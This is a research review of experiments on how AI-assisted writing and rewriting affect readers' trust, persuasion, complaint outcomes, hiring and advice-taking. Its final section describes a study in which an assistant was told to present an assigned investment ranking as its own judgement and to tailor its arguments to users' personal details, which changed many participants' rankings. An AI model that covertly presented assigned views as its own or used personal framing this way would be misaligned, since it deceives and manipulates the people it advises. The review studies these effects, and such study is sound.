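The detectors scored poorly even before the rewriting. Half the passages in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged every passage would get an F1 of 0.67. On the human-written debate posts, all four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67. They had no training for the task, and newer models may do better, but these four would have been poor filters for persuasion of any kind.

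When a detector finds no persuasion in a subtle rewrite, it may be correct, because the model may have removed the persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues had two trained annotators check 400 of the English texts. Both accepted almost 98 percent as persuasive and true to the instruction, and 88 percent when the facts also had to match. This is fairly good evidence that the persuasion was still there. However, the annotators had to know the instruction to judge whether a text followed it, and people who expect subtle persuasion may find it more readily than ordinary readers.

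The subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the human originals and had more plain statements in place of exclamations and rhetorical questions. Like the "may" in the polite complaint, "might" weakens a claim, and readers could reasonably find the weaker claim easier to believe.

### From the text to the reader

Comparing texts can show that the wording, the stance or the number of claims changed, but not whether readers believe what they read. Pauli and colleagues say explicitly that they measure a style of writing, not whether the persuasion succeeds.

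A small change in a text can have a large effect on people. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) describe a 1978 field experiment in which someone asked to use a photocopier. Sixty percent of people agreed to the plain request, and 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I need to make copies", which adds no information. The team also collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other. Some pairs had text-similarity scores of about 0.9 but received very different numbers of likes. Likes are a weak sign of persuasion, and they depend on luck and on who is online, but a similarity score clearly doesn't predict them. Decades of experiments with human-written messages have also shown that large changes in a text can have very little effect.

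Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate what their political rewrites could do to public opinion. In the model, people repeatedly update their opinions to a weighted average of two things: the opinion they started with, which gets a weight of λ, and the opinions in the posts they see, which get the rest. An AI editor pulls every post towards some fixed opinion and leaves a fraction *m* of the original distance. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by the editor's one-off bias multiplied by

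(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, this comes to about 1.9, so the network nearly doubles the bias. The bias grows because people absorb the edited opinions and then write new posts, which the model edits again. In simulations on a real network of Twitter connections, with 60 percent of users relying on Gemma 3 12B, opinion on abortion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

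Experiments with people have supported the basic model of social influence. But the weight readers give to an edited post is an assumption here, and the multiplier depends heavily on it. If λ were 0.8, the multiplier would be about 0.2, and the network would shrink the bias instead of amplifying it. Measuring the real weight would require testing readers. There is some reason to expect that they respond to light edits, since Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that writers came across differently even when a model had only reworded a paragraph they had finished.

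## Reader experiments: how AI-assisted writing changes trust and opinion

To measure how readers respond to AI-assisted writing, researchers need pairs of texts in which the same person expresses the same opinion with and without a model's help. Röttger and colleagues collected about 4,500 such pairs in the summer of 2025. A year later, they tested some of them on readers, who trusted the writers slightly more and changed their minds slightly more when a model had helped. It is much less clear that tone was the reason. In smaller experiments that come closer to changing tone alone, tone affected what people thought of the sender or the conversation more reliably than it affected their opinions or actions.

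### One opinion, two paragraphs

The 1,501 writers were British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Each received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

The researchers gave one of these three inputs, chosen at random, to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. Models given only the rating or the bullet points had to write a paragraph of 100 to 150 words. Models given the finished paragraph had to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length.

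The writers could then edit the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63 percent of cases they preferred the model's paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone, in 16 percent they preferred their own, and in the rest they had no preference. Saving effort doesn't explain their preference for the model's version, because they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. Still, the writers faced no consequences for these paragraphs, and someone writing to an employer might check the text more carefully.

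Next, 10,017 other British adults each rated ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its author. They didn't know who had written the paragraphs, and the researchers never mentioned AI. The main comparison leaves out cases where the writer preferred their own version, since people rarely send a text they like less. The table shows some of the differences.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI assistance (100-point scale) |
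|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is open to other views | −0.8 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |

The writers therefore came across as both friendlier and more extreme. The AI-assisted text sounded surer than the writers' own paragraphs. A model may add hedges such as "perhaps" and "it seems" when asked for politeness, but nobody asked for politeness here.

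Readers also guessed at the writers' backgrounds, and AI assistance multiplied the odds of a higher guess about education by 5.3. For example, a 50 percent chance that a reader would guess above a given level of education would rise to about 84 percent. Readers also thought AI-assisted writers had higher incomes and were more likely to be native English speakers.

AI assistance changed readers' impressions most for the people whose own writing had made the weakest impression. Writers who had seemed unconfident (the 10th percentile) gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident (the 90th percentile) gained fewer than 3. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The assistance could help someone who has a firm opinion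 and struggles to put it into words, but the loss of accuracy suggests that this isn't the usual case.

When asked how far they would accept AI making their writing seem clearer, the writers gave an average of 81 out of 100, but they gave only 35 for making their political views seem more extreme. They still approved paragraphs with both changes, and a warning made no reliable difference in a follow-up experiment.

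### When the paragraph was already finished

Two thirds of the AI paragraphs in the experiment started from a rating or a list of bullet points. Writing a paragraph from either is closer to ghostwriting than to rewriting, so the differences in the table probably overstate the effect of asking a model to polish a finished text.

Röttger and colleagues also calculated the distortion separately for each kind of input. They calculated the average change in each of the 20 impressions that readers had rated on 100-point scales, then averaged the sizes of those changes, ignoring direction.

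| What the model received | Average distortion (points) |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A finished paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A finished paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to everyday rewriting. The models had the writer's whole argument and instructions to keep its length, and the writer could correct the result. Readers' impressions still changed by about half as much as when the model had only a number.

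Telling the model the writer's reasons barely changed the distortion (10.2 points against 10.5), but giving it the writer's paragraph roughly halved it. This suggests that much of the impression a writer makes comes from their wording, although a paragraph also contains more detail than a list of bullet points.

Tone probably doesn't account for all the distortion from rewriting, since models sometimes change the claims even when told only to correct grammar. Average distortion across all inputs was between 8.6 and 8.8 points for each of the three models, so the effect is not limited to one company's product. But all three date from 2025, and newer models may rewrite differently.

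### Trusting the author, agreeing with the text

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether readers' impressions change what they do. They recruited 802 new readers for a trust game, an economics experiment in which people show trust by sending money to a stranger. In each of four rounds, a reader received 20p, read a paragraph, and decided how much of the money to send its author. Readers were told that the author would receive three times that amount and could return any share of it. Sending a lot made sense only for a reader who expected a fair return. In reality, no authors were making decisions, and the researchers paid readers one and a half times whatever they had sent.

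The same month, 7,996 other readers took part in a test of persuasion. They rated their agreement with five political propositions, each before and after reading a paragraph. Four paragraphs argued about the proposition. The fifth covered an unrelated topic, such as coral reefs or lighthouses, to measure how much answers changed without an argument.

Both experiments used pairs of paragraphs from the original study. In half the pairs, AI assistance had changed readers' impressions very little, and in the other half it had changed them a great deal. Each reader saw one paragraph of each of the four kinds and never saw two on the same proposition.

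| Advantage of the AI-assisted paragraph | All pairs | Least distorted pairs | Most distorted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to the author (out of 20p) | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Shift towards the author's opinion (100-point scale) | +1.41 | No significant difference | +2.87 |

The overall gain in trust is about 8 percent of the stake. The gain in persuasion is small for any one reader. Someone who would have ended at 50 after reading the writer's own paragraph would end at about 51.4 after reading the AI-assisted one.

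There is fairly strong evidence that, for this set of paragraphs, the AI-assisted versions persuaded people more than the originals. The samples were large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned paragraphs to readers.

### Whether tone was the cause

Both experiments used only pairs in which the model had worked from bullet points rather than rewriting a finished paragraph. The researchers dropped pairs where the writer preferred their own text, then kept the 200 with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. The 4.8-point distortion and the 1.41-point gain in persuasion therefore come from different kinds of text, and together they don't show that asking a model to reword an email makes it more persuasive. The overall gains are also averages of two extremes, so they could be higher or lower than the gain from a typical AI-assisted paragraph.

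A model that turns two bullet points into 120 words has to add material, which may include an example, a consequence or a reason that the writer never thought of. The writers had to expand their bullet points too, but readers found the models' paragraphs far more informative, the largest change in the first table. In the pooled experiments on human-written messages, adding evidence was one of the more effective choices, while more intense language had almost no average effect. Extra information is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the persuasion as a confident tone.

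The comparison between high and low distortion doesn't settle whether the effects follow from distortive AI or from AI assistance as such, though Röttger and colleagues conclude that distortive AI seems to be responsible. The distortion score averages impressions of informativeness, clarity, confidence and much else, so a pair could score high because the model added facts, tidied up a muddled argument, or wrote in a confident tone.

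The researchers also measured distortion instead of assigning it at random. The most and least distorted pairs came from different writers on different propositions, and the models changed impressions most where the original writing was weak. The most distorted pairs therefore probably include many poor human paragraphs, and a model's version could easily be more persuasive than those. In the least distorted pairs, the writer may already have written much as the model would, which would help explain why neither version was more persuasive.

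A better test of tone would use the pairs in which the model rewrote a finished paragraph. People could check each pair claim by claim, discard those where the content had changed, and show the rest to new readers. Detecting a difference of about one point would take thousands of readers, but the persuasion experiment was already that large.

Extra information probably doesn't fully explain why AI-assisted text seems trustworthy. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. One set of chains began with a 195-word news story about library repairs that contained 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. On average, about nine of these remained, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps.

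Across the experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. The experiments do not isolate the effect of tone, because the model was summarising, and a short text with no awkward qualifications may seem more credible for that reason alone. The steep early losses suggest that a few passes could matter, even though hardly anyone passes an email through a model 100 times.

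### If readers know about the AI

Readers in the trust and persuasion experiments had no reason to think about AI, which is probably realistic for most everyday messages. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who weren't told how a message was written assumed that a human had written it and formed a good impression of the sender. People who knew that the sender had used AI judged the sender harshly.

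*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyzed 990 evaluations by 261 participants and found that learning of AI involvement generally made the author seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was steepest for social and personal writing, where readers felt that sincerity and effort were lacking. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use.

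The gain in trust therefore seems to depend partly on readers not knowing that a model helped with the writing. A beautifully worded apology may be well received until the recipient learns that a model wrote it. Using a model for a contract query is less risky, since few people expect such a message to express personal feelings.

### Politer arguments about guns

An older experiment comes closer to changing tone alone. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about American gun laws for an online chat. The experiment ran in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had 1,574 participants.

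In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3. At every other turn, the software stopped that person's message before it went out and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was more polite. The writer could send or edit one of these, or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

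The rewritten messages contained more positive emotion, more hedging and more acknowledgement of the other person, but covered the same topics in much the same proportions. Partners who received at least one of them rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher in conversations long enough for all four planned interventions. Fewer than half of the participants were in conversations that long. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no sign that these effects had lasted.

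Opinions on gun policy changed no more in conversations with the assistant than in conversations without it. The researchers had expected this and found it reassuring, because they wanted people to feel understood and weren't trying to change their minds. The result is evidence that a kinder tone can improve an argument between people without swaying them towards either side.

The result may not apply to all polite messages. The check on content was coarse, since "ban these rifles" and "perhaps we could limit these rifles" share a topic even though the second is a weaker proposal. Softer wording might also have made partners more willing to listen but weakened the argument, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A model told to be polite and also win the argument might have been more persuasive.

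### Haggling over a bicycle repair

*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people accept advice about tone when they are negotiating, and a third on how the other side responds. Hagedorn and Klinger collected the data in 2023 with a small program they had trained to recognise positive and negative messages. The program only gave advice, and people rewrote their messages themselves.

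The 1,532 participants in the first two experiments imagined negotiating with a repair shop over the price, warranty and delivery time for a bicycle repair. Each wrote one sentence to the shop. The assistant then recommended sounding "friendly", to make a good impression, or "assertive", to get a better offer. For some participants, the assistant detected the message's tone and recommended a different one, and for some of these it also highlighted a word to reconsider. For everyone else, it picked the recommended tone at random. The table shows how many participants chose to change their message.

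| Recommendation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the message, with a highlighted word | 63.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted to the message, no highlight | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Chosen at random | 35.9% | 40.0% |

Hagedorn and Klinger conclude that people accept advice more readily when AI fits it to their message. The results are consistent with this, but one comparison is odd. Some people in the random group happened to get advice to switch tone, so they saw the same thing as people who received fitted advice without a highlight. Yet fewer of them changed their message, about 36 percent in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second. Something other than the advice may have differed between the groups.

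In the second experiment, 53 percent of people changed their message when advised to be assertive, compared with 45 percent when advised to be friendly. The researchers had expected people to prefer the friendly advice. The first experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. This may be because people negotiating a bill care more about the price than about being liked.

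In the third experiment, 408 people played the role of the shop. Each read ten of the customers' messages, some original and some revised, without knowing that software had been involved. They answered on nine-point scales.

Friendlier revisions worked as intended, raising ratings of positive tone from about 3.8 to 4.7 and agreement that the customer would be enjoyable to work with from about 3.8 to 4.6. The assistant told customers who received assertive revisions that assertiveness would improve their chances of a good offer. Those revisions did sound more negative, but they reduced willingness to make concessions from about 5.2 to 4.7 after fitted advice and to 4.2 after random advice.

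Anger won concessions in some earlier negotiation studies. Hagedorn and Klinger suggest that the recipients in their own study may have found the toughness inappropriate, or had no reason to take it seriously because they had no real sale to lose. A shop that needed the business might respond differently.

Some of the revisions also changed more than tone. One customer had asked for £15 off because of a shorter warranty, and the friendly version kept the sum and the reason and added only thanks and appreciation, which makes it a fair test of warmth. Another customer had been "a bit happy" but wanted the same warranty. In the assertive version, this customer demanded a lower price or a longer warranty and threatened to go elsewhere. A shopkeeper who refuses may be responding to the ultimatum rather than the tone. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about what people do when told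 to sound assertive than about the effect of an assertive tone by itself.

### Playful and professional emails at work

All of these recipients knew they were taking part in research. *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) tested tone in real work emails. Over three weeks, 121 employees at six companies wrote some emails unaided and had GPT-5 rewrite others in either a playful or a professional tone. Every employee used all three methods, so the researchers could compare the methods within each person's emails. They collected 16,880 emails.

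As intended, the playful rewrites were more positive in tone than unaided emails, and the professional ones were less so. But neither directly changed how often recipients opened the emails, or how often or how quickly they replied. This is probably the most relevant result available for the many people who ask a model to make a routine email sound more professional, and it suggests that they shouldn't expect more replies.

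Ben-Zion and Lazebnik are more optimistic about tone. They found that a given employee's more positive emails were more likely to get a reply, and they argue that AI influences recipients indirectly by changing how positive an email is. That is possible, but the emails also differed in subject. Someone with good news will write a more positive email and may well get more replies, regardless of how a model changes the wording. Recipients were also more likely to open positive emails, a decision they normally make before reading most of the text.

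## Field records: complaints and job applications written with AI

Someone who replies to a colleague's email risks almost nothing. A bank that grants a refund loses money, and an employer who hires the wrong person may lose much more, so both have a reason to consider more than the wording. Records of such decisions suggest that better presentation has still helped people win refunds and get hired. But most of these records date from 2021 to 2024, when fewer people wrote with AI. On one large job platform, employers began to give less weight to well-tailored letters soon after the launch of a tool that writes them.

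### Complaints to American financial firms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies, and publishes many of them with the firm's response. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024.

The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers ran every complaint through a commercial detection program, which estimates the probability that a model wrote a text. They counted a complaint as AI-written if the estimate was 99 percent or more, and as human-written if it was 5 percent or less. Almost no complaints met the 99 percent threshold before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which suggests that the program rarely misclassified human writing as AI-written. By March 2024, 9.8 percent of complaints met it. The writers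 presumably used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

After ChatGPT's release, firms granted money or another remedy for 49.3 percent of the AI-written complaints and 39.9 percent of the human-written ones.

The 99 percent threshold probably picks out text that a model mostly wrote. If someone wrote a complaint themselves and asked a model to make it more polite, the result may well have scored lower. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of ghostwriting than of a change in tone.

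### Who chose to use AI

A gap of this size could appear even if AI made no difference. Suppose that organised people, who keep their receipts, win relief 60 percent of the time, and everyone else wins it 30 percent of the time. If two thirds of AI users are organised but only one third of other people are, AI users will win 50 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. Researchers call this selection, because different kinds of people chose to join each group.

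The subject of the complaint matters too. The odds of relief were about 46 percent higher for AI-written complaints overall, and about 22 percent higher after Shin and colleagues adjusted for time trends and about 200 types of issue.

To deal with the remaining selection, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables. This method requires something that makes people more likely to use AI but doesn't otherwise affect whether they get relief. They used the share of households in the complainant's zip code with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. They also infer that the people who used AI would have done worse than others without it, which is plausible if many of them found it hard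 to write in English. If so, selection made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was.

The estimate is reliable only if the assumption about zip codes holds. Neither feature predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but can't rule out differences that arose later. For example, AI may have led new kinds of people to complain in some areas. A chatbot may also have helped with content by telling people which rule their bank had broken. The researchers adjusted for content using embeddings, but these can easily miss one added claim.

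### The same complaints, edited

Three experiments come closer to isolating the effect of presentation. For the first two, the researchers had ChatGPT edit each of 20 real complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism. Participants imagined handling complaints for a firm, read five on different subjects, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

| Participants | Gain from editing (7-point scale) |
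|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | +0.31 |
| 303 people with experience in finance | +0.32 |
| 406 people with experience in finance, new complaints, lengths matched | +0.17 |

For comparison, in a pilot study of older complaints, people rated those that had won money about 0.5 points higher than those that hadn't. Editing therefore made a worthwhile difference, although participants in these experiments weren't deciding how to spend a firm's money. The smaller gain in the third experiment suggests that extra length may have contributed to the gains in the first two, but the third experiment also used different complaints.

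Shin and colleagues describe the facts as constant, which is probably close to true, though models asked for light edits sometimes change a claim. The experiments also provide little evidence about politeness. When the researchers asked 212 people what they would want a model to improve in such complaints, clarity scored highest and politeness well below it.

### When the firm's reader is a model

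Firms increasingly use language models to sort complaints and propose remedies, and these models may respond to style differently from human readers. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite complaints from the same public database in 36 styles, meant to sound like people of different ages, regions, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, then chose the remedies.

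The models gave slightly more generous remedies when complaints were written in styles that sounded older, college-educated or higher in status. But on 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the rate at which they awarded money never differed between styles by more than half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style.

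Individual complainants could still be unlucky, because two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact. One checking model flagged material changes in 3.3 percent of rewrites and another in 11.7 percent, but decisions were also inconsistent among the rewrites that neither model flagged. Most of the inconsistency came from incidental differences in wording, the order of the options and random noise, so a complainant couldn't have exploited it by choosing a particular tone.

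Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in the same plain, polite style before the decision. This removed about nine tenths of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and status, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more consistent. Shin and colleagues proposed building AI writing help into the bureau's complaint form, partly to help people who write badly. Priest's result suggests that whoever builds it should test it on the system that will read the complaints.

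### Half a million résumés

A randomised trial avoids selection bias because help is assigned at random. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial on an online job platform in June and July 2021. Half of the 480,948 new jobseekers in the trial got a writing assistant while they filled in the profile that serves as their résumé. The assistant, which was not a language model like ChatGPT, underlined errors, suggested corrections and gave some advice on tone and style. The jobseekers decided which suggestions to accept.

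The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who wrote something in their profiles and whose profiles the platform approved. Employers hired about 3.1 percent of those without the assistant in their first month, and 3.3 percent of those with it. That is a relative increase of 8 percent (confidence interval 3 to 13 percent), or about one extra person hired for every 400 who got help.

The assistant mainly changed how résumés were presented. It didn't make them longer, and people who had it didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay. The average share of correctly spelled words rose only from 96.4 to 96.5 percent, with most of the improvement among the worst spellers. The researchers couldn't see which suggestions people accepted, so they can't separate the effect of tone from that of fewer mistakes.

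Good writing might help a jobseeker in two ways. On what van Inwegen and colleagues call the clarity view, it lets the employer see more easily what the person can do. On the signalling view, the employer treats the writing itself as evidence of ability. Employers appeared about equally satisfied with the workers they hired, giving an average private rating of 8.84 out of 10 to those with the assistant and 8.835 to those without it. If the assistant had merely disguised weak candidates, its users should have received lower ratings.

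van Inwegen and colleagues take this as support for the clarity view, and it is some of the best evidence that polish can help the reader as well as the writer. However, the extra hires were only about one in 14 of the hires in the assisted group, so their ratings barely affected the average. The data make it unlikely that these workers were a full standard deviation worse (about 2.3 points), but they could have been somewhat worse without anyone noticing.

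### How polish loses its value

The signalling view goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that an action can be good evidence of ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 50 are strong candidates. A letter tailored to the details of the job takes a strong candidate ten minutes and a weak one an hour, so 40 of the strong candidates write one but only 10 of the weak ones do. An employer who picks up a tailored letter has an 80 percent chance (40 out of 50) of having found a strong candidate.

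If everyone has a model that writes such a letter in seconds, all 100 applicants send one, and the employer's chance of picking a strong candidate falls to 50 percent, the same as picking at random. The letters may be better than before, but they no longer help the employer choose. A strong candidate who still writes without a model also loses out, because the employer can't tell that letter from the rest.

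The first people to use the model do well because employers still read a good letter as a sign of effort. This may partly explain why readers in the laboratory trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more. A trial in which few applicants have help therefore can't show what will happen when most do. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected newer writing tools to "ruin" writing as a signal.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

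Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this argument on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they addressed the particular job. The later figures below come from after 26 March 2024.

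| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was worth real money to a worker. Employers had good reason to value it, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely to do the job well. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI writing tool, introduced in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

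Galdin and Silbert scored clear English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience separately from tailoring, and found that they had no significant effect on hiring. The signal that lost its value was evidence that the applicant had read the job description, which is closer to content than to tone.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These often-quoted figures, calculated from data collected before ChatGPT, describe an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

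*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025; revised November 2026) studied the launch of the platform's tool more directly, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a reply from the employer by 5.2 percent, though the second result is not robust. The correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52 percent, starting in the first month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as expected from the numerical example.

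Employers instead put more weight on workers' platform records, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. The loss of the signal is therefore much better established than any harm to hiring quality, at least over the first five months.

Scores for application letters on Freelancer.com were more spread out in 2024 than before ChatGPT. This makes the employer's problem worse if the spread reflects skill with AI rather than skill at the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows mathematically that as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate what they submit, the benefit of screening by those submissions shrinks towards zero, however well the screening rule is designed.

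### Scientific manuscripts

Scientific papers show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing its word choices with those in the originals.

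The researchers measured complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024. In the preprints, it also appeared for promotional language.

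Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written prose often disguises weak research, but they say their data don't establish cause. The detector works best on text that authors left mostly unedited, so the most complex AI-assisted abstracts may come from the least careful authors. If so, the complex prose would indicate carelessness.

AI assistance alone is a poor reason to distrust a paper. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) draws on 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that such assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality, although its sample excludes articles that journals rejected. AI assistance is also too common to help much in sorting papers, since most biomedical publications now show signs of it (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026).

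### Readers change their habits

There is no equally good follow-up on complaints, so the 6.9-point advantage may have shrunk since early 2024. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the US bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, though the bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers rather than AI. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has had a surge of complaints compiled with AI and now advises people to "submit something short and to the point".

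Employers who receive too many application letters to read may use a model to evaluate them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that these evaluators can favor letters from particular models regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could then gain an advantage just by using one of those models to write the letter.

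## Advice experiments: same recommendation, different tone or framing

People who ask a chatbot for advice read the response themselves, whereas cover letters and complaints go to someone else. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can control both what it recommends and how it presents the recommendation. Researchers can therefore run cleaner experiments by fixing the recommendation in the instructions, changing the presentation, and seeing whether people decide differently.

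*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) notes that research on the wording of AI explanations had mostly studied users' opinions of the system and largely left their decisions unexplored. Several experiments from 2026 help fill this gap. Tailored framing changed people's decisions in one and made the assistant less persuasive in another, while changes in tone had no reliable effect on decisions. People's ratings of an assistant were also poor predictors of how much it influenced them.

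### Three drug companies

In June 2026, OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that lets users connect their financial accounts and store details of their finances. The company illustrated the feature with two answers to the same question about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one also mentioned the user's salary and location.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether such details change what people do. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The companies were real, but the researchers called them A, B and C and removed the names of their drugs. Participants saw market data for each company, along with one case for investing and one against. There was no correct order, and the first rankings included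 all six possible orders.

The software gave the assistant one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant had chosen, and the assistant presented it as its own judgement. The assistant always stated its ranking first, then argued for its first choice, compared first with second and second with third, reviewed the ranking in terms of growth and risk, and restated it. It could use only facts that participants could also see, and it could not ask them to change their ranking.

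The researchers varied two things independently, which gave them four groups of 60.

| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched style | Plain statements in a flat tone | Tone, punctuation, hedging and length fitted to the participant's personality test (for an extravert, exclamation marks and emojis) |
| Tailored framing | No details of the participant's life or values | Every reply tied to the participant's job, age, household, income or location, with their values presented as priorities |

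With tailored framing, someone who valued stability might read that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

A model writes each reply afresh, so it could easily have changed the content along with the framing. Rahman and colleagues had another language model check all 240 conversations. The assistant had defended its assigned ranking in every one and had covered about the same amount of evidence in each condition. This is a good check on the quantity of evidence, but a weaker one on whether the tailored arguments were also better.

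### What changed the rankings

Without tailored framing, 35.0 percent of participants changed their ranking after the conversation. With it, 59.2 percent did. The difference of 24 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The results for the four groups were:

| | No tailored framing | Tailored framing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat style | 27% | 55% |
| Matched style | 43% | 63% |

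Participants can change their ranking without moving closer to the assistant's, so the researchers also measured the distance between the two rankings. They counted how many places each company was from its position in the assistant's ranking and added up the counts. With three companies, the total is 0, 2 or 4. For example, if the assistant ranks the companies A, B, C, a participant who begins with B, A, C starts at a distance of 2, which falls to 0 if they adopt the assistant's order.

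On average, people moved 0.98 closer to the assistant's order without tailored framing and 1.48 closer with it. Tailored framing multiplied the odds of greater movement by 2.04 (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. But total reshuffling rose by more than this movement did, from 1.02 to 1.72, so some of the extra reshuffling brought people no closer to the assistant's order.

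Matching the assistant's style to the participant's personality raised reconsideration from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, but the increase was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. Matching also brought people no closer to the assistant's ranking (they moved 1.22 on average with matched style and 1.25 without).

The style treatment was weaker, though. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of how well the assistant's way of talking suited them rose only from 4.7 to 5.2, while their ratings of how much it had used their personal situation rose from 3.4 to 5.6. A more obvious style match might have had a larger effect.

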